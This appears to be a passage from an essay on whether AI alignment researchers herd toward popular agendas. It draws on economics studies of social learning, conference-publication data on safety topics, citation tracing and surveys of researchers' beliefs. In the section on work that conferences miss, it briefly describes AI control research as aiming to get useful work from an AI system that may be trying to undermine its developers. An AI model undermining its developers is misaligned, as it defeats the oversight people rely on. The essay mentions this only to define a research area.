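| Wrong refusals | 3.9% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
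| Wrong acceptances | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Total benefit to patients (102.6 if they knew true quality) | 64.9 | 88.6 | 102.2 |

Seeing refusals made patients waste more good kidneys, but it also saved them from nearly all the bad ones, so they did better than if they had ignored one another. Knowing the reasons for the refusals helped far more than seeing the refusals alone. These figures rest on the same assumptions as the model, but they agree with the binary model, in which sharing evidence works better than watching choices. A newcomer to alignment who knows only that others passed over agent foundations is like a patient far down the queue. She may treat someone's decision not to work on the agenda as evidence against it, even if that decision had more to do with a visa.

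Employers seem to draw similar inferences about job applicants. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which long unemployment lowered applicants' chances, because employers took it as a sign that others had rejected them.

### Films that open better than expected

Success can also lead to more success, but this is hard to show because a good film would sell many tickets every week even if nobody talked about it. Moretti (2011), in *Social Learning and Peer Effects in Consumption*, compared each film's opening-weekend ticket sales with what cinema owners had expected, which he inferred from the number of screens they gave it. He treated a film that sold many more tickets than expected as a positive surprise.

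Suppose cinemas expect two films to sell a million tickets each in their first weekend, but one sells 1.2 million and the other 0.8 million. If both audiences halve every week and nobody influences anybody, the first film will always sell 1.5 times as many tickets as the second. If people learn from those who went first, the ratio should grow. Moretti found that sales did diverge this way, especially for films that audiences knew little about beforehand. He estimated that social learning accounted for 32 percent of the sales of a typical film that opened better than expected.

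People might instead want to see whatever their friends have seen, so that they can talk about it. Moretti tested this using the weather, which changes the size of an opening audience without changing the film. If popularity itself attracted people, a film that opened well because of the weather should also do better in later weeks, and he found that it didn't. But other economists later found that when weather raised a film's opening audience, the gain roughly doubled over the next five weekends, with no sign that it depended on the film's quality. This suggests that people do go partly to share an experience.

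Even if Moretti is right, much of the effect may not be herding. Someone who tells her friends that a film is funny gives them evidence, as a researcher does when she describes an experiment to colleagues. Ticket sales can't show how many people relied on such reports and how many noticed that the cinema was full.

### When a field loses its star

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this idea with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. A death changes who leads a topic but not what past experiments showed about it. The scientists' average age at death was 61, and 185 died suddenly, which gave their colleagues no time to prepare.

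The economists defined a small subfield around each paper that a star had led in the last five years of their life. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died of cancer in 2003, published a paper in 1998 on how yeast forms spores. A search algorithm found 72 articles related to it, using words in titles and abstracts as well as the subject headings that professional indexers assign. The algorithm ignored citations and co-authorship, so a subfield could include people the star had never met.

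The comparison group came from the work of 5,809 stars who were still alive. The economists matched each paper by a dead star with papers from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations, and whose senior author was a living star of about the same age. One match for the yeast paper was an article on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not. By the time of the death, subfields in the two groups averaged 76 and 77 papers and had followed similar trends.

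Activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but it declined more slowly in the subfields that lost a star. Without a comparison group, an analyst might have concluded that the deaths harmed the subfields. The star's former co-authors published less than their counterparts in the comparison group, while everyone else published more. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written about 11 percent of the papers, so an increase of that size would offset a loss of about 70 percent of their output. The counts exclude the star's own papers.

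The extra papers came mostly from people new to the subfield, not from the star's established competitors. The papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. So people with useful ideas had apparently stayed out of the subfield while the star was alive.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used control of grants and journals to keep others out. Only about 3 of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. After the deaths, outsiders mostly entered subfields where the star had been especially accomplished, which suggests that they had been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. The star's allies may have kept some outsiders out even after the death. Fewer outsiders entered a subfield when it relied on a narrow set of ideas or techniques,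 when its members collaborated closely, or when the star's main collaborators could limit access to funding and publication. Azoulay and colleagues call part of this evidence suggestive.

But a star's death may simply remove a strong competitor. If she would probably have solved the next problems first, the priority rule gave others good reason to work elsewhere while she was alive. The paper's findings count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which people were waiting to take over her unfinished work. Those people would have drawn on the same literature, and her competitors within the subfield would have been best placed to take over. But outsiders with new approaches might also have expected a famous rival to get most of the credit, and counts of papers can't distinguish that calculation from deference.

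On either account, scientists' choices depended on who led a subfield as well as on the evidence. The star's influence kept people out of the subfield rather than drawing too many in. In alignment, a dominant researcher could do both, attracting many people to an agenda while discouraging them from trying a different approach to its central problem. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure. Most biomedical researchers work in small, fairly separate subfields, whereas a few companies employ a large share of alignment researchers.

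### When a topic wins a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, examined more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched prizewinning topics with others that had grown similarly before the prize. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40 percent more papers than their matches and gained 37 percent more newcomers and 47 percent more star scientists.

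Prize committees, however, may choose topics that are already about to grow. Suppose ten topics have grown equally fast, but the committee's members know from colleagues that one of them has several breakthroughs on the way. If they give it the prize, it will outgrow its matches even if nobody else notices the award. The study's main answer to this objection is to match topics on past growth, but that can't remove the effect of such foresight. Jin and colleagues also found that funding did not account for the faster growth of prizewinning topics.

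They found that topics grew more when a prize was specific to one discipline, honoured recent research or came with money. The result for recent research fits the idea that a prize directs people towards work they can still join. It also fits the idea that committees foresee growth, since a well-informed committee could best anticipate it in recent topics. And even if the prize itself attracted people, they may have been deferring to it, perhaps sensibly, as expert testimony about the topic's merits.

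### Events in alignment that could serve

No published study appears to have used an event of this kind to test whether alignment researchers herd. Several types of event could be used, but each would require conditions that are hard to meet.

A leading researcher's change of topic usually makes a poor natural experiment, because people tend to change topic when they learn something. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind researchers published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders along with their decision to work on other things. A change of employer is more promising if the researcher moves for personal reasons and keeps the same agenda. An analyst could then check whether newcomers become less interested in the agenda at the researcher's old workplace and more interested at the new one.

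For this comparison to work, the number of jobs on the agenda would have to stay the same in both places. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, another AI company, in May 2024, OpenAI also disbanded the team he had co-led, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. A graduate who then chose Anthropic might have gone because of Leike or because the jobs were there. Azoulay and colleagues also had 452 deaths to study, while there might be only a handful of comparable departures in alignment, so one unusual case could decide the result.

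An alignment prize would be a useful natural experiment if the organisers kept the judges' scores. In a contest with twenty entries and five winners, the entries ranked fifth and sixth probably have similar merit. If, over many contests, agendas that narrowly won attracted more newcomers than agendas that narrowly lost, the prize would be the most likely cause. The analyst would still have to separate the effect of the judges' endorsement from the effect of the money, perhaps by comparing prizes with large and small cash awards.

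Headcount errors in curated lists such as Arb Research's annual review could provide another test. Suppose a list credited an agenda with 40 researchers when it had 14, and the editors corrected the figure a year later. Newcomers during that year would have seen an inflated figure, with no change in the evidence for the agenda. An analyst would need several such errors, and some assurance that newcomers read the list and believed it. Comparing agendas that the editors accidentally left out with similar ones they included would be a weaker test, because editors are more likely to overlook an agenda that few people work on, so the omissions may not be random.

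Funders sometimes close for reasons unrelated to what they fund. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that supported AI safety among other causes, stopped operating in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. The collapse had no bearing on which alignment agendas were promising. An analyst would need to know how much each agenda had relied on the fund to compare heavily dependent agendas with others that had been growing at the same rate. But OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month. If ChatGPT made some agendas look more urgent, and those agendas had relied on the fund more or less than others had, the comparison would mix the effects of the two events.

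The closure would also mainly show how money affects agendas. To learn about herding, the analyst could check whether people who had never needed the fund, such as company employees, also left agendas that had lost researchers. Even this would not be conclusive, because a smaller agenda produces fewer results and offers fewer collaborators, and people could leave for those reasons without imitating anyone.

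A mentoring programme that admits applicants above a cut-off score may offer a larger sample. Applicants just above the cut-off closely resemble those just below it, so later differences between the two groups probably result from the programme. Economists call this design a *regression discontinuity*. It works only if reviewers cannot nudge their favourites over the cut-off and the analyst can find out what rejected applicants went on to do. If admission increased the share of applicants who chose interpretability, the reason would still be unclear, because admitted fellows get training, a mentor and new evidence as well as peers.

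A programme could better isolate the effect of peers by using scores to divide admitted fellows between two groups with the same teaching. Suppose one group happened to contain many interpretability enthusiasts. If fellows whose scores narrowly placed them in that group chose interpretability more often than those who narrowly missed it, their peers would be the most likely cause. But the peers might have persuaded them with good arguments, so the analyst would also need to ask fellows for their independent impressions at the end.

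Sample size would still be a problem. The dossier experiment would need about 708 people to detect a ten-point shift, and a regression discontinuity usually needs more people than an experiment to be equally precise. If 50 people in each round scored close enough to the line, reaching even 708 would take 14 or 15 rounds. A programme that runs two rounds a year would need at least seven years, unless several programmes pooled their records.

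## What publication data show about AI safety topics

Alignment researchers have already published thousands of papers, while experiments on the researchers themselves would need hundreds of volunteers. A paper shows what topic its authors worked on, but not why they chose it.

A public tracker released in July 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

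| Year | Classed as safety | Safety share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics:

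| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause failure) | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards (such as filters that block harmful output) | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
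| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control, strategy and forecasting, model organisms, biorisk and AI welfare | 27 | 1.2% |

A standard way to measure how concentrated these papers are is to square each topic's share and add the results:

*C* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₁₇²

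*C* is the chance that two papers drawn at random, with replacement, are on the same topic. Here it is about 0.164. If papers were divided equally among *n* topics, *C* would be 1/*n*, so the field is as concentrated as one with about six equally sized topics (1/0.164 ≈ 6.1).

The papers are clearly clustered, but that number depends partly on how the classifier divides them into topics. Combining adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, which all concern attacks on models and defences against them, would reduce it to 4.2. Splitting interpretability into three equal parts would raise it to 9.0, and Arb Research's 2025 review divides interpretability into 14 agendas.

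### Work that conferences miss

The tracker leaves out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and blog posts, which make up much of AI safety research. Its creators therefore present it as a record of how safety is entering mainstream AI research, not a survey of the whole field.

Counts of AI control research depend heavily on which kinds of publication are included. Researchers in this area design ways to get useful work from an AI system even if it is trying to undermine its developers. The tracker has only 9 control papers in eight years, while Arb Research's review, which includes preprints and forum posts, lists 22 outputs on control from a single year.

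Staff numbers give another picture. A 2025 headcount of organisations doing technical safety work found about 620 full-time staff. It put each organisation in a single category, which allows a rough comparison with the conference papers:

| | Share of conference papers, 2019–2026 | Share of staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28% | 20% |
| Evaluations | 2% | 16% |
| AI control | 0.4% | 2% |
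| Agent foundations | 1% | 1% |

Far more people work on evaluations than the topic's conference papers suggest, perhaps because organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute often publish their results as reports. The figure for papers also understates the topic somewhat because it covers only dangerous-capability evaluations. The interpretability headcount is rough too, because it includes all 40 of the safety staff attributed to Anthropic. Without them, interpretability's share would be 13 percent.

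Arb Research's review estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models after observing their behaviour. That is nearly the size of the entire field in the other headcount, mainly because Arb counts the teams at AI companies that refine models after their initial training. The other headcount includes 15 safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Whether iterative alignment or interpretability is the most crowded agenda therefore depends on whether engineers who make a commercial chatbot behave well count as alignment researchers.

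According to the review's *Methodology* page, candidate links were found and sorted with software and then checked by hand, but a reader from one of the groups it covers reported that the titles of all three of the group's listed outputs were invented. The number of links also grew from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, although the field's growth rate given on the same page, about 20 percent a year, would have produced only about 360. Most of the increase probably reflects a more thorough search, so an agenda's length in successive reviews would be a poor measure of its popularity.

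### Two histories of interpretability

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The paper is mainly about how rarely safety research addresses racism, but its appendix also traces the field's topics over time. They found that safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers, a rise similar to the tracker's.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two projects used almost the same four classes, many of the same papers, and language models from the same Chinese company, DeepSeek. If those models tend to misclassify ordinary robustness work as safety research, both counts will be too high. Silva and Oduro checked their results with a model from another family. The two models' results matched 98 percent of the time on which papers to keep as safety or ethics, and 85 percent of the time on a paper's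 broad group of topics.

The two projects differ on the early history of interpretability. According to the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability was the largest group in 2020 and its share then fell. The counts below are calculated from their percentages:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
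| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability, including monitoring | 19 (55.9%) | about 417 (32.5%) |
| Attacking, testing and constraining models | 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | about 8 (0.6%) |

Definitions explain part of the disagreement. Silva and Oduro counted adversarial robustness as safety only when it concerned large language models or AI agents, and classed similar work on narrow image-recognition systems as reliability. Their set covers more conferences than the tracker but has only 127 papers on adversarial robustness, compared with the tracker's 298. They also counted interpretability research on very small models as safety if it helped explain how models work in general. Both rules make interpretability look larger in the early years, when fewer people were studying large language models.

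They also included three conferences on language processing, where researchers were already examining what language models had learned. The early counts are also small. The tracker has 26 safety papers for 2020 and Silva and Oduro have 34, so a few borderline classifications could change which topic came first. If five of the 19 interpretability papers had been classed as reliability papers, interpretability's share that year would have been 48 percent. Silva and Oduro mark the shares for years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable.

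The percentages can also mislead, because a topic's share can fall while its number of papers rises. Agent foundations went from about 6 papers to about 8, but its share fell sharply because other topics grew faster. Interpretability's share also fell, although its number of papers grew 22-fold. In these data, at least, the researchers who entered safety did not go disproportionately into interpretability. More of them worked on attacking or constraining language models, which companies were by then selling to the public.

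A broader definition of AI safety would change the results again. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* that the field has no clear boundaries, and searched for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Roytburg and Miller (2025) also used a broad definition in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Silva and Oduro's classifier labelled only 27 percent of them as safety and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

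### From a choice to a paper

Cascade theory depends on the order in which people choose, but a conference date is a poor guide to when someone chose a topic. Suppose a researcher starts an interpretability project in January 2023 and submits the paper to ICLR that autumn. The conference takes place the following spring, so her choice appears in the data for 2024.

Rejection lengthens the delay. These conferences accept between 20 and 30 percent of submissions, and authors often resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. If a paper had a 25 percent chance of acceptance each time and its authors never gave up, it would need four attempts on average. The three conferences' deadlines are about four months apart, so the three extra attempts would add about a year.

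Publication delays may be why the largest proportional jump in the tracker, from 101 papers to 370, came in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The timing fits many researchers responding directly to ChatGPT, but it also fits a few responding and others gradually following them. For example, if a hundred researchers turned to interpretability in the same month after reading the same result, differences in how long they took to publish could spread their papers over three years, making the topic seem to have spread from person to person. If they had instead copied one another over four months, many of their papers could appear at a single conference, as if they had all chosen the topic at once.

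Papers can also keep appearing after interest has faded. Papers presented at NeurIPS in December 2025 were due that May, so much of the work began before Google DeepMind published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders in March.

No study appears to have measured the delay between choosing an AI safety topic and publishing on it. Matching each conference paper with its first preprint would show how much of the delay comes from review and resubmission. To find out when researchers chose the topic, one would have to ask them or check dated records such as grant applications.

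### Safety organisations and their money

The tracker's creators searched the full texts of safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such links in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could retrieve, or about 16 percent. The number of linked papers grew 30-fold, while the number of unlinked papers grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

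This counts against the idea that the growth in safety papers came mainly from a small community whose members copied one another. Most of the 2026 papers came from people with no visible tie to that community. The search missed about 10 percent of affiliations, by its creators' estimate, but correcting for that would raise the community's share of 2026 papers only to about 17 percent.

The newcomers may still have herded. A doctoral student with no link to a safety organisation can choose interpretability because Anthropic's work on it is famous, or because everyone else in her department is doing it. A better test would compare the topics of papers with and without links to safety organisations, year by year. If the organisations moved into a topic first and other researchers consistently followed two years later, imitation would be more plausible, but so would the possibility that the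 organisations had better information or released useful tools. The comparison would therefore mainly identify topics worth investigating further.

Funding seems to explain little of the growth directly. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the philanthropic funder credited most often. It is acknowledged in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute, but those 120 are only about 5 percent of the papers whose text the creators could retrieve. A funder can also influence topics indirectly, for instance by paying for the fellowship where a researcher first learned about interpretability, and her later papers might never mention that funder.

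The timing of grants gives mixed evidence on whether money draws researchers to a topic. If it does, grants should rise before papers do. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, grants for governance rose before publications did, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. In interpretability, preprints matching a narrow set of related terms rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025 with very little itemised grant money, although company and university salaries may have paid for much of that work. Shared funders also make herding harder to test for, because people with the same funder may make similar choices without following one another.

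### Who works with whom

Manski's reflection problem arises partly because analysts don't know whose choices a researcher watches. Co-authorship is a clue, since people usually know what their collaborators work on. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences, leaving out authors with only one paper, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

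They also found that a chain of up to five collaborations connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. In the shuffled networks the figure was 53 percent, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network and would exist even if there were no divide.

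The study compares safety with ethics. It doesn't measure whether interpretability researchers are cut off from people in scalable oversight, though the same method could. If two groups of interpretability researchers shared few collaborators but reached the same view of a technique, an outsider would have more reason to think they had judged it independently. They might still have read the same posts, which co-authorship data can't show. Co-authorship can also result from a shared choice of topic rather than cause it, because people look for collaborators who already work on what interests them.

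### Sudden growth is common in AI

When a topic grows from a few papers to hundreds in three years, it may look like herding. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found this pattern of growth in several parts of AI. They extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences between 2017 and 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year mentioned language models up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew more steadily.

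Papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to work out the specific computations inside a network, numbered 13 in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Such rapid growth was common in AI at the time, so speed alone gives no reason to suspect that alignment researchers are especially prone to herding. Khanbayov and Kurban do not try to explain why topics grew. Diffusion models took off after researchers showed that the method worked well, and that success would have attracted people whether or not they were also following the crowd.

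The five conferences also grew overall, from 8,733 accepted papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, so a topic with a constant share of papers would have more than doubled its count. Khanbayov and Kurban say a topic has exploded when its yearly paper count reaches at least three times its 2022 level. A topic could meet that test in 2025 if its share of papers had risen by only about a third since 2022.

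They also looked for early signs of an explosion, such as a recent first appearance, fast growth and a presence at several conferences. Of the 71 topics that showed all these signs in 2022, 19 (27 percent) later exploded, compared with 13.5 percent of all the topics they monitored. Interpretability was one of the explosions they missed, because the term was too old to count as new.

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that researchers use these signs to choose a direction. Anyone who did so without asking why a topic was growing would be relying on social proof. If enough people followed the advice, fast-growing topics would attract more researchers and grow even faster as a result. The signs could then become more accurate at predicting which topics would be popular without becoming any better at identifying good ones.

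A new name can also look like a new topic in keyword data. "Pre-trained language models" peaked at one conference in 2021 before "large language models" absorbed it, so some of the apparent surge was a change of vocabulary.

### New agendas or new names

In one forum exchange among alignment researchers, a participant claimed that promising new agendas had become much rarer over the previous five years. Another thought the opposite, because groups and agendas seemed to be multiplying. Someone replied that groups were indeed multiplying, but that almost every agenda on a recent list was at least five years old, though some had changed form. They gave the example of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, which they considered a version of scalable oversight.

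Both sides could be right, because they may have been counting different things. Eliciting latent knowledge and debate both address the difficulty of supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor, but they use different methods, so they count as one agenda when grouped by problem and two when grouped by method. According to the *Methodology* page of Arb Research's review, work can count as an agenda because it shares similar methods, similar aims or a social circle. Arb Research also reorganised the review's categories in 2025, so the number of agendas listed can't show whether the field has become more varied.

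*A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, many of them small specialists in existing topics, which supports the claim that groups multiplied. It also shows that an old agenda can persist under another name. Its last recorded event for reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people will approve of, is from 2017, but the work continued as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preprints on that method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as it became standard practice in the AI industry. An analyst who tracked only the older name would conclude that researchers had abandoned the idea when its use was in fact spreading.

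People in the exchange offered several reasons why newcomers might join old agendas instead of starting new ones. Norms of intellectual modesty might discourage newcomers from trusting their own ideas, which would be deference. The first people in the field might have been unusually talented. Or alignment might be so hard that joining an existing agenda is much easier than inventing one, in which case newcomers would cluster even if they ignored one another's opinions. Nobody in the exchange had data that could distinguish these explanations, and publication counts wouldn't have helped because all three predict more papers on old agendas.

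### Following a claim back to its evidence

Citations, unlike counts of papers, can show how much evidence supports a widely repeated claim. The best-known example is Steven Greenberg's 2009 study of a belief about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Many papers stated that beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, was produced in patients' muscles and damaged them.

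Greenberg collected the English-language papers in the medical database PubMed that addressed this belief and recorded how they cited one another. The 242 papers and 675 relevant citations he found formed 220,553 separate chains of support. Chains can multiply quickly without any new experiments. If ten new papers each cite ten reviews, and each review cites the same five experiments, there are 500 chains from five experiments.

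Greenberg identified several ways in which the belief had gained unearned authority. Authors tended to cite studies that supported it and neglect those that weakened it. Papers with no data of their own repeated it, which made the literature behind it look much larger. Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in applications for research grants, so the belief was also helping people get funding.

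A researcher could do the same for the claim that debate between AI systems helps a less capable judge reach the right answer. She would first choose the exact wording, because "debate helped judges answer questions about a short story" is a much weaker claim than "debate lets people supervise superhuman AI". Then she would collect the papers and forum posts that make the claim, note what each one cites for it, and follow the citations until she reached an experiment, a mathematical argument or a claim with no support given.

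Suppose a researcher finds 80 papers and posts that support a claim. Twenty give no source for it. Another 36 trace back to the same two experiments, 14 to a proof about idealised debaters, and 10 to a paper that only proposed the idea. If both experiments used the same set of questions, so that their errors had a correlation of 0.6, they would provide as much evidence as 2 / 1.6, or 1.25, independent experiments. Someone who had read all 80 papers and posts might still find the evidence overwhelming.

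She would also need to search for experiments on debate without relying on these citations, since authors may have ignored unfavourable results. If she found four experiments in which debate didn't help, and only 5 of the 80 papers and posts mentioned any of them, that would suggest citation bias. She would have to read the four experiments before deciding, because there might have been a good reason to leave them out, such as using debaters that were models too weak to argue coherently.

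Convergence on a narrow base of evidence can be justified. All 80 authors might have studied the two experiments carefully and found them convincing. They might also have had unpublished results, especially if they worked at AI companies. Asking them what they had read and what they had tested themselves would help to distinguish justified convergence from herding.

Dates would also help. Suppose most debate researchers joined the agenda in 2022, and the two experiments began in 2023. The experiments might justify staying, but they can't be why those researchers joined.

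## Surveys of private views, perceived views and deference

Publication records don't show what researchers were thinking when they chose their topics, but surveys can collect this information. Three kinds of survey question help to detect herding: what researchers think when answering anonymously, what they believe their colleagues think, and whose judgment they rely on.

Anonymity protects people who don't want to admit an unpopular view, but it doesn't undo influence that has already changed their minds. A student who defers to her supervisor about interpretability will sincerely give the supervisor's opinion on an anonymous form. To learn her independent impression, a survey has to ask for it separately from her overall view.

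The main explanations for a crowded agenda predict different answers:

| | Own reasoning | Overall view | Beliefs about colleagues' views | Whose judgment they rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified convergence | Usually favours the agenda | Favours it | Could be right or wrong | Mostly their own |
| Cascade | Often opposes it | Mildly favours it | Usually right | Whoever chose earlier |
| Deference to experts | Often opposed or missing | Matches the experts' view | Usually right | A few people they can name |
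| Conformity | Often opposes it | Often opposes it | Often overestimate support | Their own, but they don't act on it |

People who judged an agenda for themselves may not know what their colleagues think of it, because their conclusion never depended on that, while those who followed their colleagues will often know because they have been watching them.

People who conform can easily misjudge what their colleagues think, because they see only what their colleagues do. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for a group whose members mostly reject a view in private but believe that most of the others accept it. For example, 70 of 100 interpretability researchers might privately consider the agenda overrated, while each of them believes the other 99 are enthusiastic about it. Anonymously surveying researchers about both their own views and what they think their colleagues believe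 would expose the mistake.

### Alignment researchers in 2024

AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research, ran a survey of this kind in early 2024. About 125 alignment researchers took part, nearly all of whom had seen a LessWrong post about it. They rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, then predicted how the alignment community would rate the same statements. They also rated how promising they found broad groups of research agendas, which the company took from an early edition of the *Shallow Review*.

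Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work on current models, such as removing deception or adjusting behaviour through further training. They were less keen on getting AI systems to solve alignment themselves, and least keen on theory. Respondents predicted this ranking accurately.

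Most respondents did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Most also did not think that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

Researchers can consistently rate interpretability as the best agenda available and still think the field needs others. But researchers who follow the popular agendas despite private doubts might give the same answers. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. The survey didn't test this, and the company says openly that it prefers neglected approaches.

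Respondents misjudged their colleagues on two other subjects. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that the community did. They also generally rejected the claim that alignment is incompatible with capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, but they expected their colleagues to accept it.

How far these results apply to the whole field depends on who answered. One forum user, who had started the survey and given up, suspected that the respondents were mostly junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about 80 percent had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year. Their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit lab that works on AI control, and 18 percent said they helped lead an alignment organisation. These figures are good evidence that most respondents worked on alignment,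 but the respondents were not a random sample of the field. People who read LessWrong may know one another's opinions better than those of alignment researchers who don't read it.

### What an accurate prediction rules out

Respondents' predictions of how others would rate interpretability were not much higher than their own ratings. They would have been much higher if most respondents had privately thought interpretability overrated while believing that everyone else admired it. This is fairly good evidence that pluralistic ignorance was not sustaining support for interpretability in 2024, at least among people like those who answered.

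The other forms of herding would have left the predictions just as accurate. In one imaginary field, 100 researchers each examine interpretability alone, 70 decide that it is the most promising agenda, and they then learn of one another's conclusions. In another field of 100, 3 researchers reach that view by examining interpretability, and 67 others adopt it from them. A survey would find 70 percent support in both fields, and a typical prediction of about 70 percent. If anything, predictions should be more accurate in the second field, because its members formed their views by paying attention to one another.

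An average prediction can be accurate even when nobody knows what anyone else thinks. If each person assumes that her colleagues agree with her, the 70 supporters will predict support and the other 30 will predict opposition, so the average prediction will match the real division of opinion. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole AE Studio result, because the same respondents believed that the community disagreed with them on timelines.

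To tell the two imaginary fields apart, a survey would have to ask the 70 supporters for their independent impressions. AE Studio's published results don't include such a question.

### A neighbouring field that misjudged itself

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were much less accurate about some of their colleagues' views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed them in May and June 2022. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed what share of their colleagues would.

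| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem | 47% | 17% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) | 65% | 88% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
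| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% |
| Most recent research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track | 35% | 42% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |

The benchmark figures are close to what pluralistic ignorance would produce. Nearly nine in ten respondents thought the field chased benchmark scores too much, but they underestimated how many colleagues agreed. Someone who overestimates her colleagues' faith in benchmarks has more reason to keep reporting scores she considers unimportant. But reviewers who expect such scores would keep the practice going even if everyone knew how unpopular it was.

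Some of the gaps may come from how the survey measured predictions. Respondents chose among five ranges, from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. If everyone had picked a range at random, the average would have been about 50 percent. So the 47 percent predicted for the claim about scaling might reflect uncertainty as much as a belief that half the field agreed. Michael and colleagues mention this pull towards the middle as a possible explanation. It can't account for the gap on the statement about linguistics and cognitive science, where the prediction was below 50 percent and actual agreement was well above it.

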